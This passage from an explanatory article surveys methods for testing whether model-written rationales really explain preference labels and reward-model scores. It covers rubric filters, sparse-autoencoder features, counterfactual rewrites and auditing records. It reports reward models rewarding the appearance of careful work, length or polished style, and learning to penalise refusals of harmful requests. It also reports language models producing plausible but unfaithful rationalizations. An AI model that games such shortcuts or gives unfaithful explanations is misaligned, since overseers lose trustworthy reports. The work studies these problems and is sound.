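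This filter is much weaker than the one in *Inverse Constitutional AI* because, when there are only two responses, it tests each rubric on the pair it came from. For the question about ocean animals, "The answer should be a bare list with no introduction" favours A and would probably pass, whether or not the annotator cared about introductions. An empty rubric would also pass whenever the model would have chosen the preferred response without a rubric. Running the filter with an empty rubric would show how much of its pass rate comes from the model's existing preferences.

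In a later step, Liu and colleagues make the rubrics more general by training a second model to write them from the prompt alone, so it can't learn criteria that require seeing the responses. With this model's rubrics, a judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 70.1% across the benchmarks, compared with 57.7% when the same base model wrote its own rubrics and judged without the extra training. In one example, the prompt asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges picked a response that broke this limit, while the rubric-based judge checked the limit first and picked the correct response.

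These results show that the rubrics are useful for judging, but not that they explain the original choices. Part of the OpenRubrics data would allow a direct test of whether they do. For some prompts with explicit instructions, programs set the labels by checking whether each response followed every instruction. Because the reason for each of these labels is known exactly, one could count how often a rubric written with knowledge of the label names the instruction that the losing response broke.

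*CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter, keeping a rubric only if it leads a model to the recorded label. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tells the model which response was preferred and asks for two to six criteria that this response satisfies "strictly more" than the other. The prompt doesn't cover the case where no such criteria exist.

A rubric can predict preferences well even if its criteria contribute little to the prediction. *PReMISE* (2026) audits rubrics on four preference datasets, including a rubric made by an earlier method called Auto-Rubric. On average, only 3% of that rubric's 20 criteria, or less than one criterion, applied to a given prompt. The rubric still predicted preferences with 68.7% accuracy, so much of that accuracy may have come from the judge's general sense of quality.

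### Finding patterns without asking for reasons

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid rationalization by never asking a model why a response won. They convert each response in a pair into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes the difference using a fixed set of 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

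A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on new pairs, and the researchers drop the description if it doesn't predict where the feature is active. They use the preference labels only at the end, in a regression that estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. The model that describes the features is never shown which response won, so its descriptions can't be rationalizations of that preference.

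Across seven datasets, these few features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their own choices. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. This is evidence that the features overlap with the reasons people give, although those reasons may be inaccurate.

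The patterns still need interpretation. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model told that one of these responses lost might instead write that the annotator disliked environmental advice, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data could nevertheless learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

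In one case, Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns such a pattern. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win, often because the other response complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on this data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change on other skills. Since they changed only these labels, the experiment is strong evidence that the pattern affected what the reward model learned.

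Movva and colleagues' method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and it found the preference against refusals, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed. But they left out questions with objectively correct answers because the vectors the method uses are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. A model that explains individual pairs could notice a wrong answer, so explanations from a model told which response was preferred may still be worth collecting as hypotheses.

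### Changing a response and scoring it again

Testing a reason on a reward model requires no annotator, because the model's own scores show whether changing a feature makes a difference.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. For each one, GPT-4o makes the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring response better. The researchers then check whether the edit reverses the reward model's preference. In one example, a user asked for advice about school exams. A vaguer version of the higher-scoring response scored lower but still beat the other response, while a version that encouraged cheating lost to it. Edits that fail to reverse the preference also show which differences didn't decide the result.

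The main difficulty is changing one feature of a text without changing others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they began with a consonant. A reward model scored one original at −7.6 and the rewritten version at −5.6, which suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling.

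Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. If $y$ has the feature, let $y'$ be a version without it and $y''$ a version of $y'$ with the feature restored. They estimate the effect of the feature as the average of

$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y') \quad\text{instead of}\quad r(x, y) - r(x, y').$$

In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the correct spelling and scored −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, as it should be.

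When Reber and colleagues applied this method to leading reward models of the time, length mattered much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They conclude that the supposed bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may not hold for every model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. So a rationale that credits a win to a response's length or detail needs to be tested on the particular reward model.

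Rewriting twice works only if both rewrites make the same unintended changes. In the ocean pair, removing "whales" from response B also shortens it, and adding a third animal lengthens it again, so the change in length doesn't cancel out. A better edit would replace the third animal with other words of about the same length, as in "Common ocean animals include various sharks and dolphins."

### How often plausible reasons fail

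He and colleagues tested the reasons that models give when they are told which response a reward model scored higher. They used 300 pairs of responses, with three reasons for each pair. A reason passed only if adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response raised that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response reduced its score. The table shows the percentage of reasons that passed both tests for each of three reward models.

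| Source of the reasons | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 15 attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Small model trained on test results | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

More than 60% of GPT-4o's reasons failed at least one test. Some didn't fit the response they were supposed to favour. When another model was given a single reason and both responses, it matched between a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4o's reasons to the lower-scoring response. An auditor who accepted GPT-4o's explanations as a record of what these reward models reward would therefore often be wrong.

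The small model in the last row first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasons. He and colleagues then tested the model's own suggestions and used DPO to train it to favour those that passed over those that failed. This made its reasons more reliable than GPT-4o's on all three reward models, though most still failed.

Some reasons that pass are true of the reward model but would be poor reasons for a person to prefer the response. One prompt asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. Both responses are wrong. The higher-scoring one works through several steps and gets 24, while the other says only that $v = 4$. The proposed reason was that the first response shows its steps. Removing them lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the other response raised that score by 1.3. The reward model seems to have rewarded the appearance of careful work.

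Passing the test can also be misleading, because the edits sometimes change more than the named feature. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed reason was that the better response answers directly before giving context. The editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the other response, and its score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But that response contained a confused statement about cattle having wings, so the new sentence also made it clearer and more accurate. In the opposite test, the editing model moved the answer after the explanation but also reworded the explanation. The pass rates would be easier to interpret alongside pass rates for irrelevant edits, since almost any edit raises or lowers the score.

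He and colleagues also used the reasons to correct the reward models, which is another test of the reasons. They added suspicious features, such as padding or a more polished style, to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other response. RM-Mistral's score on a benchmark of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the reasons.

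### A reward model's habits change as it learns

A written rationale stays the same, but a reward model can come to rely on different features as training continues. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simple edits to the preferred response that remove headings and lists, cut repetition or make the tone more neutral. The editing rules are stricter for math and code, where every number has to stay the same.

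Let $m$ be the preferred response's lead in score over the rejected one, and $m'$ its lead after an edit. The change $|m - m'|$ indicates how much the model relies on presentation, and the method adds a penalty if $m'$ falls below zero, which means that the edit reversed the preference. The average over all edits is the pair's sensitivity $s$. During training, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s),$$

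so the reward model learns less from pairs where presentation matters most. If one edit reduces a lead of 2.0 to 1.8, then $s = 0.2$ and the pair keeps 80% of its weight. If the lead drops to −0.2, the weight falls to the minimum of 10%.

This helped most on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. But when the researchers calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Results improved steadily as they updated the sensitivities more often. This means the same pair can be harmless at one point in training and encourage a shortcut at another, so a fixed explanation of the pair cannot show which features the finished reward model relies on.

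The method is a limited test of rationales because it edits only preferred responses and covers only a few kinds of presentation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful information. For example, a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a reward model that scores a response higher for that reason isn't necessarily relying on a shortcut.

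### What an auditor should record

The invented figures from earlier also show what an auditor needs to know to weigh a rationale. The most basic detail is whether the explaining model was given the label, or whether someone used the label to choose which rationales to keep. This can be hard to tell from published data. For instance, a reader of the R-Align references might not realise that many of them come from a model that was given the label.

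The number of attempts matters because a pipeline can retry until it produces a convincing rationale. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one convincing rationale in three attempts is $1 - 0.05^3$, or 99.99%, for a right label and $1 - 0.15^3$, or 99.7%, for a wrong one. Finding one would raise the auditor's confidence only from 70% to 70.1%. The record should include rejected attempts and any refusals, because failures are stronger evidence about the label than successes.

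The most useful additional evidence is the rationale the same model writes when told that the other response won. Suppose it again writes convincing rationales for 95% of the responses that deserved to win and 85% of those that didn't, and that its two attempts are independent. The table shows how confident an auditor should be, after reading both rationales, that the response originally labeled the winner deserved to win, if the auditor was 70% confident beforehand.

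| Which rationales are convincing | How often this happens | Probability that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.75% | 70% |
| Only the one for the recorded label | 11.25% | 89% |
| Only the one for the opposite label | 7.25% | 41% |
| Neither | 0.75% | 70% |

In about four out of five cases, the auditor learns that the model can argue equally well for either response, and the small gain from the first rationale disappears. In the rest, the auditor learns far more from comparing the two rationales than from reading only one. Raters should see both responses but not the label, because their ratings may otherwise follow it.

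The record should also state who or what set the label. If a program set it, an auditor can look up the real reason. If a reward model set it, the auditor can test the stated reason by editing the responses and scoring them again. The auditor should then save the version of the reward model, the full text of each edited response and all the scores, including those from edits that didn't have the expected effect. An auditor who has only a rationale and a label can't tell whether anyone tested the rationale.
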